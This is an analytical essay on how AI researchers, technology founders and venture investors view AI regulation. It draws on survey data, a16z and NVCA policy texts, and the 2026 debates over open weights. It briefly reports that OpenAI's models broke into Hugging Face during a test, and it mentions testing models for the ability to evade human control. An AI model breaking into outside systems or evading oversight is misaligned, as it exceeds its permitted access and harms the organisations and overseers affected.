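Both 2024 surveys compared people by employer. In the table, the first four rows come from Pew Research Center and the last four from O'Donovan and colleagues.

| Answer | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |
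| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 55% | 63% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% |
| Companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47% | 43% |
| Hype is the main worry | 4% | 7% |
| Jobs are the main worry | 7% | 9% |
| The environment is the main worry | 2% | 0% |

Company and university experts differ most, by far, in how much they trust companies. The American sample contained roughly 670 university experts and 210 company experts, so chance alone could produce a gap of about eight points between them. The 21-point gap on companies is well beyond that. The eight-point gap on government is borderline, and Pew Research Center describes the two groups' views on this as similar. Company experts were, if anything, slightly less sceptical of the government than academics were, which does not fit the idea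 that the industry's technical staff think regulators are incompetent while professors trust them.

The centre's appendix splits several answers by employer, but the question on regulation is not among them. The overall figure of 56% sets some limits. Let *u* be the percentage of university experts who answered "not far enough" and *c* the percentage of company experts, and suppose that everyone else answered like the average. Then:

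0.66*u* + 0.21*c* = 0.87 × 56

If company experts were 21 points less likely than university experts to give this answer, the same gap as on trust in companies, about 40% of company experts and 61% of university experts would have given it. If the gap were eight points, as on government, the shares would be about 50% and 58%. Both pairs fit the published total, so the survey's best-known finding on regulation may or may not describe most company experts.

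The London survey also had no direct question about whether there should be more regulation, but its question on training data is a useful substitute. Academic and industry researchers differed by four points, which O'Donovan and colleagues did not find significant. More than four in ten industry researchers would have required companies to get permission before using someone's text or images. If researchers simply adopted the policy that suited their employer, the two groups should have differed more on this question. However, not every company trains models on other people's work, and researchers at the few that do so on a large scale may answer differently.

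Answers to several other questions did not differ significantly between sectors. Almost all respondents, including those in firms, agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people. Researchers in firms were also about as likely as academics to say that most people do not understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. However, they were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about those risks.

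Surprisingly, company researchers were more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry. Perhaps they see more of the sales material, or have to deliver what it promised. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since with 51 categories of worry, two or three would pass the usual test of significance by luck alone. The paper also gives the same probability, 0.00002, for the differences on hype and on the environment and for an unrelated one on privacy, which may be a copying error. Even if it is, the gap on hype would be unlikely to arise by chance in a sample of this size.

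Experts in the American survey differed more by gender than by employer. 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country, a gap of 27 points, compared with eight points between companies and universities. The published tables don't show how many of the company experts were men. If the share of men were ten points higher at companies than at universities, that alone would make the company group almost three points more optimistic. The university group also includes many students, who may differ from professors in ways that have little to do with working at a university.

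Despite these weaknesses, comparisons within one survey are the best available evidence on how views differ by employer. Both groups answered the same question in the same period, and neither had to answer in public, so differences in wording and publicity cannot explain the gap. However, the gap may exist because researchers who distrust companies avoid working for them, or because those who join come to trust them more. Distinguishing these effects would require surveying the same people before and after they changed employers.

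"Company" also covers employers as different as hospital software firms, banks and OpenAI, and neither of the two large surveys reports frontier companies separately. Field and colleagues' interviews suggest that the distinction between frontier and other companies matters, but they did few interviews, and the Cybernews survey of October 2026 was too small to compare employers reliably. The two large surveys predate the Hugging Face breach by almost two years, and company researchers' trust in their employers may have changed since.

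These results don't measure founders' views separately. The American sample may include some founders, because founders speak at trade conferences, but nobody counted them. Company researchers trust companies more than academics do, but inferring that founders trust them even more assumes that founders differ from employees in the same way that employees differ from professors. A founder controls what the company does and usually owns much of it, while an employee can distrust the management and stay for the salary or the research. Among the company experts, 39% had little or no confidence in companies to behave responsibly. Few founders would say that about their own company, though they might well say it about a competitor's.

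### Researchers who oppose regulation or doubt catastrophic risk

About 280 of the American experts, or 28%, worried more about too much regulation. Company staff made up only 21% of the sample, so even if all of them had given this answer, a quarter of the people who gave it would have worked elsewhere.

The survey did not ask researchers for their reasons, but a few appear in the free-text answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected. Four percent named regulation as their main worry, a category that includes too little of it, too much and the wrong kind. One feared "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions". Another worried most that people do not realise that current AI consists of statistical methods and is not intelligent. On this view, legislators are likely to write rules for science-fiction machines and miss what existing systems do. Only 1.4% said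 nothing about AI worried them.

Researchers who doubt catastrophic risk do not necessarily oppose regulation. One respondent dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence but worried about what criminals, armies and profit-seeking corporations would do with much simpler systems. Someone with those fears might want stricter rules than a person who worries about extinction, and would want them sooner. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose term "normal technology" the London team borrows, are similarly sceptical of superintelligence. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than restrict who can have powerful models, but they do not want AI left unregulated.

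Opponents of regulation gave more specific reasons in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford, objected that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that a motor's maker cannot guarantee that every use will be safe, and that a law requiring this would mostly discourage people from making motors.

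This is a good argument about misuse, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything customers will do with it. It is weaker for harm a model causes before it has any customers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, when rules that covered only finished products would not yet have applied.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected for a different reason: he thought it premature to worry about controlling machines smarter than people when nobody could yet design one as smart as a house cat. Waiting is reasonable if dangerous abilities arrive gradually and visibly, but if they arrive within a year or two, a law that legislators start drafting only then may be late. Scientific standing does not settle the question, because LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both supported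 the bill.

Fei-Fei Li, also of Stanford, feared that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with modified copies of their models. She feared that companies would then stop publishing models, leaving little to study for university researchers who cannot afford to train their own. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked Li to help lead a group on what California should do instead. The group recommended transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. Li had opposed one bill, and her position would have been hard to record in a survey where the only choices were for or against regulation.

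All three critics also have business roles. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, Li co-founded the AI company World Labs, and LeCun has since left Meta to start his own company. These roles don't determine whether their arguments are sound, but they make the three poor examples of academics who oppose regulation. The anonymous respondents who worked outside companies are better evidence that such academics exist.

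## What surveys of founders found, and whether values or interests produce their views

The best survey of technology founders concerned business regulation in general. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra questioned over 600 technology founders and chief executives in the last week of February 2017 and reported the results in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). Most respondents supported Democrats and wanted higher taxes on the rich, but they opposed regulation about as strongly as Republican donors did. The study also tested whether this opposition came from founders' financial interests or their values.

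### Who answered

Broockman and colleagues drew a random sample of 8,499 people listed as founders or chief executives in 2013 on Crunchbase, a commercial database of technology companies. They tested questions on small parts of this sample, wrote down their predictions, and then sent the final survey to a separate group of 4,245. Writing down the predictions first kept them from fitting their theory to the answers. They got 691 replies, a response rate of 16%, and dropped 88 people who were neither US citizens nor residents.

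The typical respondent was a millionaire who had founded and still ran a company with about 100 employees. Together, the respondents' companies had raised more than $19.6 billion. Founders whose companies had closed were underrepresented, probably because their email addresses no longer worked. Weighting the answers to match the database didn't change the results, but weighting can't correct for bias if founders with unusual politics were more likely to reply. Such bias seems somewhat less likely because technology entrepreneurs' campaign donations also went mostly to Democrats.

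In the same week, Broockman and colleagues put the same questions to 1,152 political donors (a 7% response rate) and 1,636 members of the public. About 70 people in the public sample said they were millionaires, so comparisons with that group are rough. The researchers did not treat venture investors as a separate group, so the results don't show what those investors think.

### Liberal on taxes, conservative on regulation

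Among the founders, 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% Donald Trump. They were more liberal than ordinary Democrats on social issues: 96% supported same-sex marriage, 82% favoured gun control, 79% considered abortion a matter of personal choice and 67% opposed the death penalty. On trade, 87% thought free trade agreements were a good thing, and 44% said trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of American jobs. On immigration, 56% supported an increase, 15 points more than among ordinary Democrats.

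The founders also supported redistribution. Of those surveyed, 76% supported higher taxes on people earning over $250,000 a year, and 83% supported them on people earning over $1 million. Most (82%) supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes, and 59% wanted the federal government to spend more on the poor.

Regulation was the exception, especially where it concerned employees. Among founders, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, about 50 points more than among Democratic donors or ordinary Democrats. Most founders (74%) wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of ordinary Democrats and 18% of Democratic donors, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. On a 0-to-1 index of all the regulation questions, founders were 0.15 more conservative than ordinary Republicans and only 0.05 less conservative than Republican donors.

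Broockman and colleagues also asked everyone to choose among four combined positions on regulating business and taxing the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

| Group | Regulate tightly and tax | Tax, but don't regulate tightly | Regulate tightly, but don't tax | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 18% | 60% | 3% | 19% |
| Democratic donors | 63% | 35% | 1% | 2% |
| Republican donors | 3% | 21% | 2% | 75% |
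| Democrats in the public | 54% | 36% | 6% | 4% |
| Republicans in the public | 29% | 35% | 9% | 27% |
| Millionaires in the public | 32% | 30% | 9% | 29% |

Of these groups, only founders had a majority that wanted taxes without tight regulation. In *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand, 2020), Malhotra summed up their position as letting markets operate and redistributing income afterwards. This differs from libertarianism, which would leave out the redistribution. Only 24% of founders said they would like to live in a society where government provided nothing but defence and police, compared with 44% of ordinary Democrats.

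Ferenstein, who had interviewed dozens of founders before the survey, thought their views came from optimism about progress rather than self-interest, as he explained in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*. On this view, innovation raises everyone's living standards, so government should pay for education and research and otherwise stay out of the way. In the survey, 80% would put economic growth ahead of policies that increased equality but slowed growth. Founders' support for higher taxes on themselves is also evidence that they aren't liberal only where it doesn't hurt their own interests. But this evidence is weaker than it first appears, because a tax on yearly income doesn't apply to shares that a founder hasn't sold.

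### Do founders only defend their own industry?

Broockman and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to predispositions, the general values or attitudes a person holds before considering a particular policy. Founders scored very low on authoritarianism, which the survey measured with questions about child-rearing, such as whether curiosity or good manners matters more. They scored very high on cosmopolitanism, measured by such things as holding a passport, travelling abroad and eating sushi. They also scored low on racial resentment, which other research has linked to opposing welfare spending.

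The survey measured attitudes to markets with a single question on whether entrepreneurs and other people with new ideas get too much credit compared with ordinary people who work hard. Founders rejected this idea about as firmly as Republican donors did, and more firmly than any group of Democrats. The question is a weak measure because entrepreneurs who think well of themselves would give the same answer as those who believe in markets.

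Simple demographic differences didn't explain founders' views. Those views remained distinctive when Broockman and colleagues adjusted for education, gender, age and income, and when they compared people living in the same areas. Millionaires in the general public were also more supportive of regulation than founders, so wealth alone can't explain the difference.

#### The surge-pricing experiment

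To separate values from interests, Broockman and colleagues randomly split each group of respondents in half. They asked one half whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand was high, a practice called surge pricing. They asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise their prices on a holiday. Both cases involve charging more when demand is high, but florists aren't technology companies. If founders defended surge pricing only because it helped their industry, fewer of them should have approved of the florists' price increases than of Uber's.

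Among the founders, 93% approved of Uber's pricing and 96% approved of the florists'. Among the public, 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans thought Uber's pricing was fair, and 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the florists' pricing was unfair.

This is good evidence that founders have a principle about prices and don't just side with technology companies, but it doesn't rule out an effect of interests. Since 96% approved of the florists, loyalty to technology could have added at most four points for Uber, which a survey of this size would probably miss. Florists are also business owners, and all business owners benefit from being free to set prices. The question was also about fairness, and whether people think a practice is fair doesn't determine whether they would accept a law on it.

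#### Questions that named an industry

In another experiment, respondents rated their agreement with the statement "Government regulation of business does more harm than good" on a scale from 1 to 4. Some were randomly shown a version about the technology, financial or pharmaceutical industry instead. The average answers, calculated from the published estimates, were as follows.

| Group | Business in general | Technology | Finance | Pharmaceuticals |
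|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 2.61 | 2.89 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| Democrats in the public | 2.58 | 2.77 | 2.38 | 2.48 |
| Democratic donors | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.35 | 1.59 |

(The article's text gives founders' average for technology as 2.7, but the figures in its table add up to 2.89.)

Founders rated regulating technology 0.78 points more harmful than regulating banks. Democratic donors, who had no special stake in technology companies, made exactly the same distinction, and ordinary Democrats made one half as large. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think founders were protecting their profits, though they may have been.

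The averages also suggest that founders are not hostile to regulation across the board. On regulating business in general, their answers were almost identical to those of ordinary Democrats, and they were more favourable than ordinary Democrats to regulating banks and drug companies. Their main disagreement was with Democratic donors. Most of the gap between founders and ordinary Democrats on the regulation index must therefore come from the other questions, such as those on firing workers and on Uber.

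At a reviewer's suggestion, Broockman and colleagues also analysed whether respondents wanted more, less or the same amount of regulation in three technological areas (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three others (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). On a scale from 0 to 1, founders' opposition to regulation was 0.083 higher than that of the Democratic groups in the areas outside technology. The gap was only 0.012 larger in the technological areas, a difference that could easily be chance. So founders opposed regulation somewhat more than Democrats did even in industries they didn't work in.

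However, even on technology, founders' average score was only about 0.35. If "increase" counted as 0, "stay the same" as 0.5 and "decrease" as 1, the difference between the share wanting less regulation and the share wanting more is twice the average minus one:

2 × 0.35 − 1 = −0.30

On average across the three technologies, the share of founders who wanted more regulation was about 30 percentage points higher than the share who wanted less. The same founders had mostly rejected "tight" regulation of business. These views are compatible, since someone who dislikes tight regulation may still think an almost unregulated product needs some rules.

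A question about unions also tested whether self-interest explained founders' views. Half of the founders answered about unions in private companies and half about unions of public employees, which founders don't have to negotiate with. In the first group, 76% wanted the unions to have less influence, compared with 72% in the second. This makes it hard to explain founders' dislike of unions by their own wage bills alone. But Broockman told Gelfand he was sure that self-interest accounted for at least some of founders' views.

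#### Bans and duties to inform

An earlier survey suggests which rules founders might accept. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Entrepreneur Survey on Regulatory Threats to Emerging Technologies* (2017), by Ferenstein and Garrett Johnson, also drew its sample from Crunchbase. Founders were divided over whether government could restrict or ban certain technologies, but broadly supported making companies inform their users. For example, 72% wanted Congress to override a federal restriction that stopped the genetic-testing company 23andMe from showing customers their risk of certain diseases. When the question added that the company would have to explain how uncertain the evidence was, 86% thought customers should have access.

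In that question, founders accepted a duty to inform people in place of a ban, and they might have been less keen on the same duty on top of other rules. Two advocacy groups sponsored the survey, and the published report doesn't give the number of respondents, so the percentages may be based on very few people. Still, the founders' preference resembles that of the AI researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, almost all of whom favoured transparency measures.

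### Students who had not founded a company

If founders do have distinctive values, people with those values may be more likely to become founders (selection), or founding and running a company may change people's values (experience). Either would produce the same result in a survey of people who are already founders.

Broockman and colleagues surveyed computer science students at Stanford University in March 2018, because Stanford produces more technology founders than any other US university. They also surveyed biology students there for comparison. Among the computer science students, 57% chose taxes without tight regulation, compared with 60% of founders and 39% of biology students. Computer science students also agreed with founders about surge pricing, both for Uber and for florists.

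These students had no company to protect, so owning one can't be the only source of such views. Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that the students might have been thinking of their future interests, but students who expected to become rich and cared only about their own interests would be unlikely to support higher taxes on the wealthy.

On the full regulation index, the students were less like founders. Founders averaged 0.60 for opposition to regulation, computer science students 0.46 and biology students 0.38. The two groups of students differed by 0.08, out of a total gap of 0.22 between founders and biology students. The other 0.14, nearly two-thirds of the gap, was between computer science students and founders. Experience may explain this larger difference, but so may age or further selection, since most computer science students never start a company.

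Computer science students differed most tellingly from founders on unions, which the students viewed much as other Democrats did. They already shared founders' principles about prices, but not their views about the workers they might one day employ.

The student results make it harder to explain why founders and AI researchers disagree. Computer science departments train both groups, so if people who choose computer science tend to dislike regulation, AI researchers should dislike it too. Yet in the Pew Research Center survey, twice as many AI experts worried about too little regulation as about too much. That question was about AI rather than business in general, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that the two groups diverge after they choose computer science, perhaps because of who goes on to start a company or how doing so affects their views.

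### What running a small business does

In a later study, *The Politics of Small Business Owners*, Malhotra, Margalit and Shi (2025) put more weight on experience. They surveyed 701 people who had applied for US government small-business loans during the Covid-19 pandemic and compared them with 1,586 people who had never owned a business. Owners with employees were 17.7 points more Republican on a 100-point scale of party identification, or 10.2 points after adjustment for age, income, education and other characteristics. Owners who worked alone did not differ from non-owners.

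After adjustment, people who had taken over an existing business were 10.6 points more Republican than non-owners, compared with only 2.3 points for people who had started one. If owners leaned right only because conservatives start businesses, the gap should be larger for those who started one, since inheriting a business takes less of a decision. But people who inherit a family business may also inherit the family's politics, and there was no clear difference between the two groups in how they intended to vote.

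After adjustment, current business owners were 4.9 points more Republican than non-owners, compared with 1.4 points for former owners. This fits the idea that the effect of running a business fades once a person stops, but the difference between current and former owners is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The three researchers also looked at doctors, whose education and work are similar whether or not they own a practice. Primary care doctors who practised alone, and so probably owned the practice, were 2.5 points more likely than others to be registered Republicans, after adjustment. Comparing doctors only with other doctors rules out differences between occupations as the explanation, but it's still possible that doctors who dislike being managed both set up on their own and vote Republican.

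The survey also measured three personality traits: willingness to take risks, individualism, and belief in hard work. A trait could explain owners' politics only if it was more common among owners and also associated with being Republican. None of the three met both conditions. Owners were more willing to take risks and more individualistic, but neither trait predicted party. Belief in hard work did predict party, but it was no more common among owners than among other people.

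Views on regulation passed both tests. When Malhotra and colleagues adjusted for these views, owners with employees were no longer more Republican than non-owners. Among Republican owners with employees, 31% mentioned regulation or the size of government when they explained in their own words why they were Republicans, compared with 13% of Republicans who had never owned a business.

Owners with employees appear to have scored about 17 to 18 points higher on the index of opposition to regulation, a substantial difference but smaller than the 46 points reported in the article's text. In the article's table, 46 points is how much more likely someone at the top of the index was to be such an owner than someone at the bottom. The smaller figure can be worked out from the party results. Adjusting for regulation views moved owners from 10.2 points more Republican to 5.4 points less Republican,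 a change of 15.6 points, and each point on the index went with 0.892 points of party identification. Dividing 15.6 by 0.892 gives about 17.5, and the voting results give the same answer.

The larger problem is that Malhotra and colleagues treat views on regulation as a result of owning a business, but people who already disliked regulation might have been more willing to open one. They didn't measure favourable attitudes to markets as a separate trait, although the study of technology founders had treated those attitudes as coming first. The index also included questions about how regulation affected people's own work, which employers have more to say about than employees. Malhotra and colleagues call their study descriptive and say that they can't cleanly identify cause and effect. Their response rate was 0.32%, so the results also depend heavily on the weighting.

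The two studies' findings are more compatible than their explanations suggest. Small business owners differed particularly strongly from other people on compliance and worker protections, and the owners who leaned right were those with employees. Technology founders also differed most from other Democrats on labour, and computer science students did not yet share founders' views on it. A reasonable guess is that many founders believe in markets before they start a company and turn against labour regulation after they start hiring. Views on regulation don't determine which party they support, though, since small business owners with such views leaned Republican while technology founders voted overwhelmingly for Clinton.

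### How to separate selection from experience

Testing this guess would take surveys of the same people before and after they founded a company. Let *F* be the average opposition to regulation among people who become founders, *C* the average among similar people who don't, and let 0 and 1 stand for before and after. Then:

*F*₁ − *C*₁ = (*F*₀ − *C*₀) + [(*F*₁ − *F*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)]

The left side is the gap that an ordinary survey measures. The first term on the right is selection, the gap that existed before anyone founded a company. The term in square brackets is how much more founders changed than the others, which is the effect of experience if nothing else affected the two groups differently. The 2017 survey measured only the left side, and the student survey is a rough substitute for *F*₀.

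Researchers could follow applicants who only just got into start-up programmes and those who only just missed out. The two groups should have similar values at first, so a gap that opened up later would suggest an effect of experience. Researchers could also survey founders shortly before and after they hired their first employees. The 2017 data might allow a cheaper comparison, because Crunchbase listed chief executives as well as founders. If hired chief executives had the same views as founders, that would suggest that managing a company affects views more than the decision to start one.

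For AI policy, the most useful people to study over time would be AI researchers who leave to start companies, because they move from one of the compared groups to the other. If they turned against regulation only after founding a company, the difference between the groups could not be explained by people choosing careers that suit the views they already hold.

### What the surveys can say about founders now

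Broockman and colleagues asked about self-driving cars but not about general-purpose AI or systems that might escape their developers' control. A person's dislike of labour law is weak evidence of their views on safety tests for AI models, and founders gave milder answers about specific technologies than about business in general. The sample also came from a list made in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it could include the founders of today's frontier companies only if they had run an earlier company.

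Founders' party loyalties may have changed too. Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, suspected that technology elites had moved right on Covid-19 restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but said he had no survey evidence. Altman, once a prominent Democratic donor, called himself "politically homeless" in July 2025, according to Lutz (2025), in *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself ‘politically homeless’*. Before the 2024 election, The New York Review of Books judged that still only a minority of technology elites supported Trump. Almost seven in ten people in Silicon Valley voted against him, according to Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, but most people there aren't founders. Founders who changed party may not have changed their views on regulation, since founders already agreed with Republicans about it.

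No good survey of technology founders' views on AI regulation from 2024 to 2026 has turned up. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American AI companies about how they complied with outside pressures or resisted them. Such interviews can show how founders reason, but not what most founders want, because the sample was small and partly recruited through personal contacts.

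In a more recent US Chamber of Commerce survey, 65% of small business owners worried about the compliance and litigation costs of differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 points from 2024, according to CIO Dive. The figure is poor evidence of what technology founders want, because most small businesses use AI products rather than develop them, and the Chamber lobbies for business.

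## What founders and investors ask of government, and where political donations go

There is no good survey of founders' views on AI regulation, so the best evidence is what founders and their investors have published and what they have spent money on. Most of their texts concern US law, and they differ from one another more than the label "anti-regulation" suggests. Two of the most dissimilar came from the same venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

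### The argument that delay costs lives

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) made the most sweeping case against slowing AI. He argued that everything good depends on growth, and that technology is the only lasting source of growth because populations and natural resources have limits. He also argued that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war, so slowing it would lead to deaths that he called "a form of murder". His list of enemies included "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, which calls for restraint when a technology might do serious harm, even without proof that it will. He blamed that principle for holding back nuclear power.

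The best reply accepts that delay costs lives and counts the lives on the other side too. Let *L* be the number of lives lost to a year's delay, *N* the number a catastrophe would kill, and *d* the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe. On average, the delay saves lives if

*dN* > *L*

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI could have saved all of them, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Then *d*, the reduction in risk from a year's delay, has to exceed 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 5%, the typical estimate in AI Impacts' surveys, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed a sixth of that risk. Andreessen could answer that a delay would remove none of it, or that the 5% is a guess. Both objections are reasonable, but they concern the size of the risk, which his charge of murder leaves out.

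He also cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to society. If that holds for AI, the public would bear most of the loss from a delay. But it might also bear most of the harm from an accident, and a developer who pays for only a small part of the damage will take too little care.

### Start-ups and the patchwork of state laws

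The manifesto is about technology in general, but the firm's founders turned to policy the following summer. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to technology start-ups, or "Little Tech". The firm argues that large platforms can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than start-ups can. A start-up that must change its product to comply with a new state law has to take engineers off work that might win it customers. a16z therefore warned that differing state laws could "cripple Little Tech", and asked Congress to take charge of laws on how developers design and build AI models.

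In a letter to Senate majority leader John Thune on 26 June 2025, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2025), which represents US venture investors, backed a ten-year moratorium on all state and local AI regulation. The association counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in state legislatures and argued that contradictory rules could threaten the survival of young companies. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the software company Palantir, defended the same proposal in *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*. The proposal would have used federal modernisation funds to reward states that held off on regulating AI.

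Start-ups only have to comply with bills that become law, so the figure of 1,000 overstates the burden. The best-known state safety laws also focus on large developers. New York's RAISE Act requires major AI companies to file reports on their safeguards against catastrophic risks, according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). The Daily Upside reported that California's law covers developers of highly advanced models. A ten-person company that builds an app on someone else's model would have nothing to file. A law could still hurt that company indirectly if it made large developers stop publishing models, as Fei-Fei Li feared SB 1047 might do, but a reporting requirement is unlikely to do that.

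Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues for the interests of start-ups, or "Little Tech", but its proposal for dividing AI regulation between Congress and the states would give the most certainty to companies that train models, the largest of which are not Little Tech. In a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, Congress would regulate the development of models, while states would keep the power to police harmful uses in areas such as consumer protection, civil rights and children's safety. Most start-ups use models rather than train them, so they would still face many different state laws.

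The roadmap does call for some regulation. Existing criminal and civil rights law would apply to people who use AI to break it, and children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. A federal office could test models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human control. Developers of the more powerful models would have to disclose each model's builder, release date, intended uses, languages and terms of service, and the period its training data covers. A regulator couldn't learn from these disclosures whether the developer had found a danger or done anything about it, which is the kind of information New York's law requires.

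A single national standard is a good answer to the patchwork of state laws, but its value depends largely on what it requires and when Congress passes it. NVCA wanted the moratorium "paired with" federal standards. If the moratorium came first and Congress then failed to agree, the country would have neither state nor federal rules for ten years. This is a real risk, since AP found in June 2026 that Congress had made little progress towards a national law. Members of both parties also objected to overriding the states. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter by a South Carolina Republican against curtailing state AI laws, The Daily Upside reported, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted on his state's right to act.

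### Competition with China

Both organisations also cited competition with China. Matt Perault, who leads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, told Marketplace (2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a model was a "Sputnik moment", and that the United States could not respond well if companies had to comply with different laws in different states. NVCA warned that inconsistent laws would drive money and talent abroad.

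Amodei is at least as worried about China but draws different conclusions. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he said his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. He wanted Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because he thought China could not build stronger models without them. If he is right, chip exports matter far more than the number of state reporting rules. He also wanted safety testing to become global and thought China might cooperate in preventing biological weapons. Perault's argument would be stronger with evidence that a particular state law had delayed an American model or led a developer to move abroad.

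### Open weights and concentration of power

A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, also set off the open-weights letter. The model came close to the best American models in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The letter began with 25 companies, Fortune (2026) reported, and grew to 235.

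Its central argument is that if only a few companies control advanced AI, customers depend on them, competition weakens, and a breach or failure at one company affects everyone. In the text that Microsoft published, the signers admitted that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company would miss. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for no "premature restrictions" on open models.

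Amodei agreed about access, competition and customers' control, but disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. This is a strong reply because the letter's evidence comes mainly from software, where a defender can often fix a flaw within days. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release, not a ban on open models. The tests would apply to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones from start-ups and academics.

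The two sides also disagree about distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. The signers defended it as a normal technique and wanted narrow remedies for unlawful copying, while Amodei wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. His position also suits Anthropic's business, because it sells closed models and distillation makes them cheaper to imitate. The signers had commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models and start-ups save money when they can use a model for free. Commercial interest less easily explains why Google and OpenAI signed, because both offer mostly closed models, as Axios noted.

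### What surveys of investors can show

Two surveys in 2026 found investors much more worried about AI's dangers than these texts suggest. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) reports answers from about 100 institutional investors, 105 corporate leaders and 1,000 members of the public in April. All three groups ranked safety and security as their top concern about AI. Among investors, 62% gave it one of the top three scores on a ten-point scale, while only 20% did so for competition and growth, even though the venture firms emphasize the risk of losing to China.

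Of the investors surveyed, 56% also thought companies should spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on safety, excluding infrastructure, compared with 59% of the public. Most corporate leaders (54%) thought up to 5% was appropriate.

The survey's organisers emphasised a swing in investors' answers. The share with top-level concern about safety fell from 62% to 50% in January, then returned to 62% in April, and the organisers pointed to events such as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release. With about 100 respondents in each wave, the margin of error on a change is nearly 14 points, so the 12-point swing may be due to chance. The gap between 62% and 20% is far too large to be explained that way.

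The other survey reached venture investors directly. Reframe Venture, which promotes responsible investing, surveyed 56 of them between September 2025 and February 2026 with two partner organisations. According to Fehlinger (2026), in *Pioneering VC Survey*, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Reframe's research lead gave more results in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. AI's potential to disempower its users concerned 84% of respondents, but only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as good. (Disempowerment here is about people losing control over their work and choices, a much milder idea than the permanent loss of human control in AI Impacts' questions.)

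Respondents complained more about not knowing what regulation would require than about the cost of complying. This supports part of NVCA's argument, since a pending bill creates uncertainty even if it never costs a start-up anything. It's also a reason to prefer a clear law to a moratorium that a later Congress could undo.

Neither group represents Andreessen Horowitz or its best-known rivals. Institutional investors such as pension funds usually hold shares in many established companies, most of which buy AI rather than develop it. These investors lose money when a supplier's system fails, whereas a venture fund can profit from a few big successes. The Reframe survey included venture investors, some of them from the world's largest firms, according to its research lead. But its organisers offer training in responsible AI and had spent months meeting funds at conferences and workshops on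 the subject, so investors who think responsible AI is a waste of time had little reason to reply.

A few firms write most of the policy papers and, according to donation records, a single firm can supply most of the money. Even a perfect random sample of venture funds would reveal little about these firms' views. The best-known firms have campaigned for the federal government to override state AI laws, but neither survey's published results include a question on this.

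### The statements of September 2026

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, disagreed.

These statements changed who publicly sided with whom more than they changed individual positions. Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing in July and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. OpenAI's position changed most clearly, but a demand for national rules is compatible with what the company wanted in June, which the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) described as regulation by the federal government alone. A mandatory federal law could be stricter or weaker than New York's.

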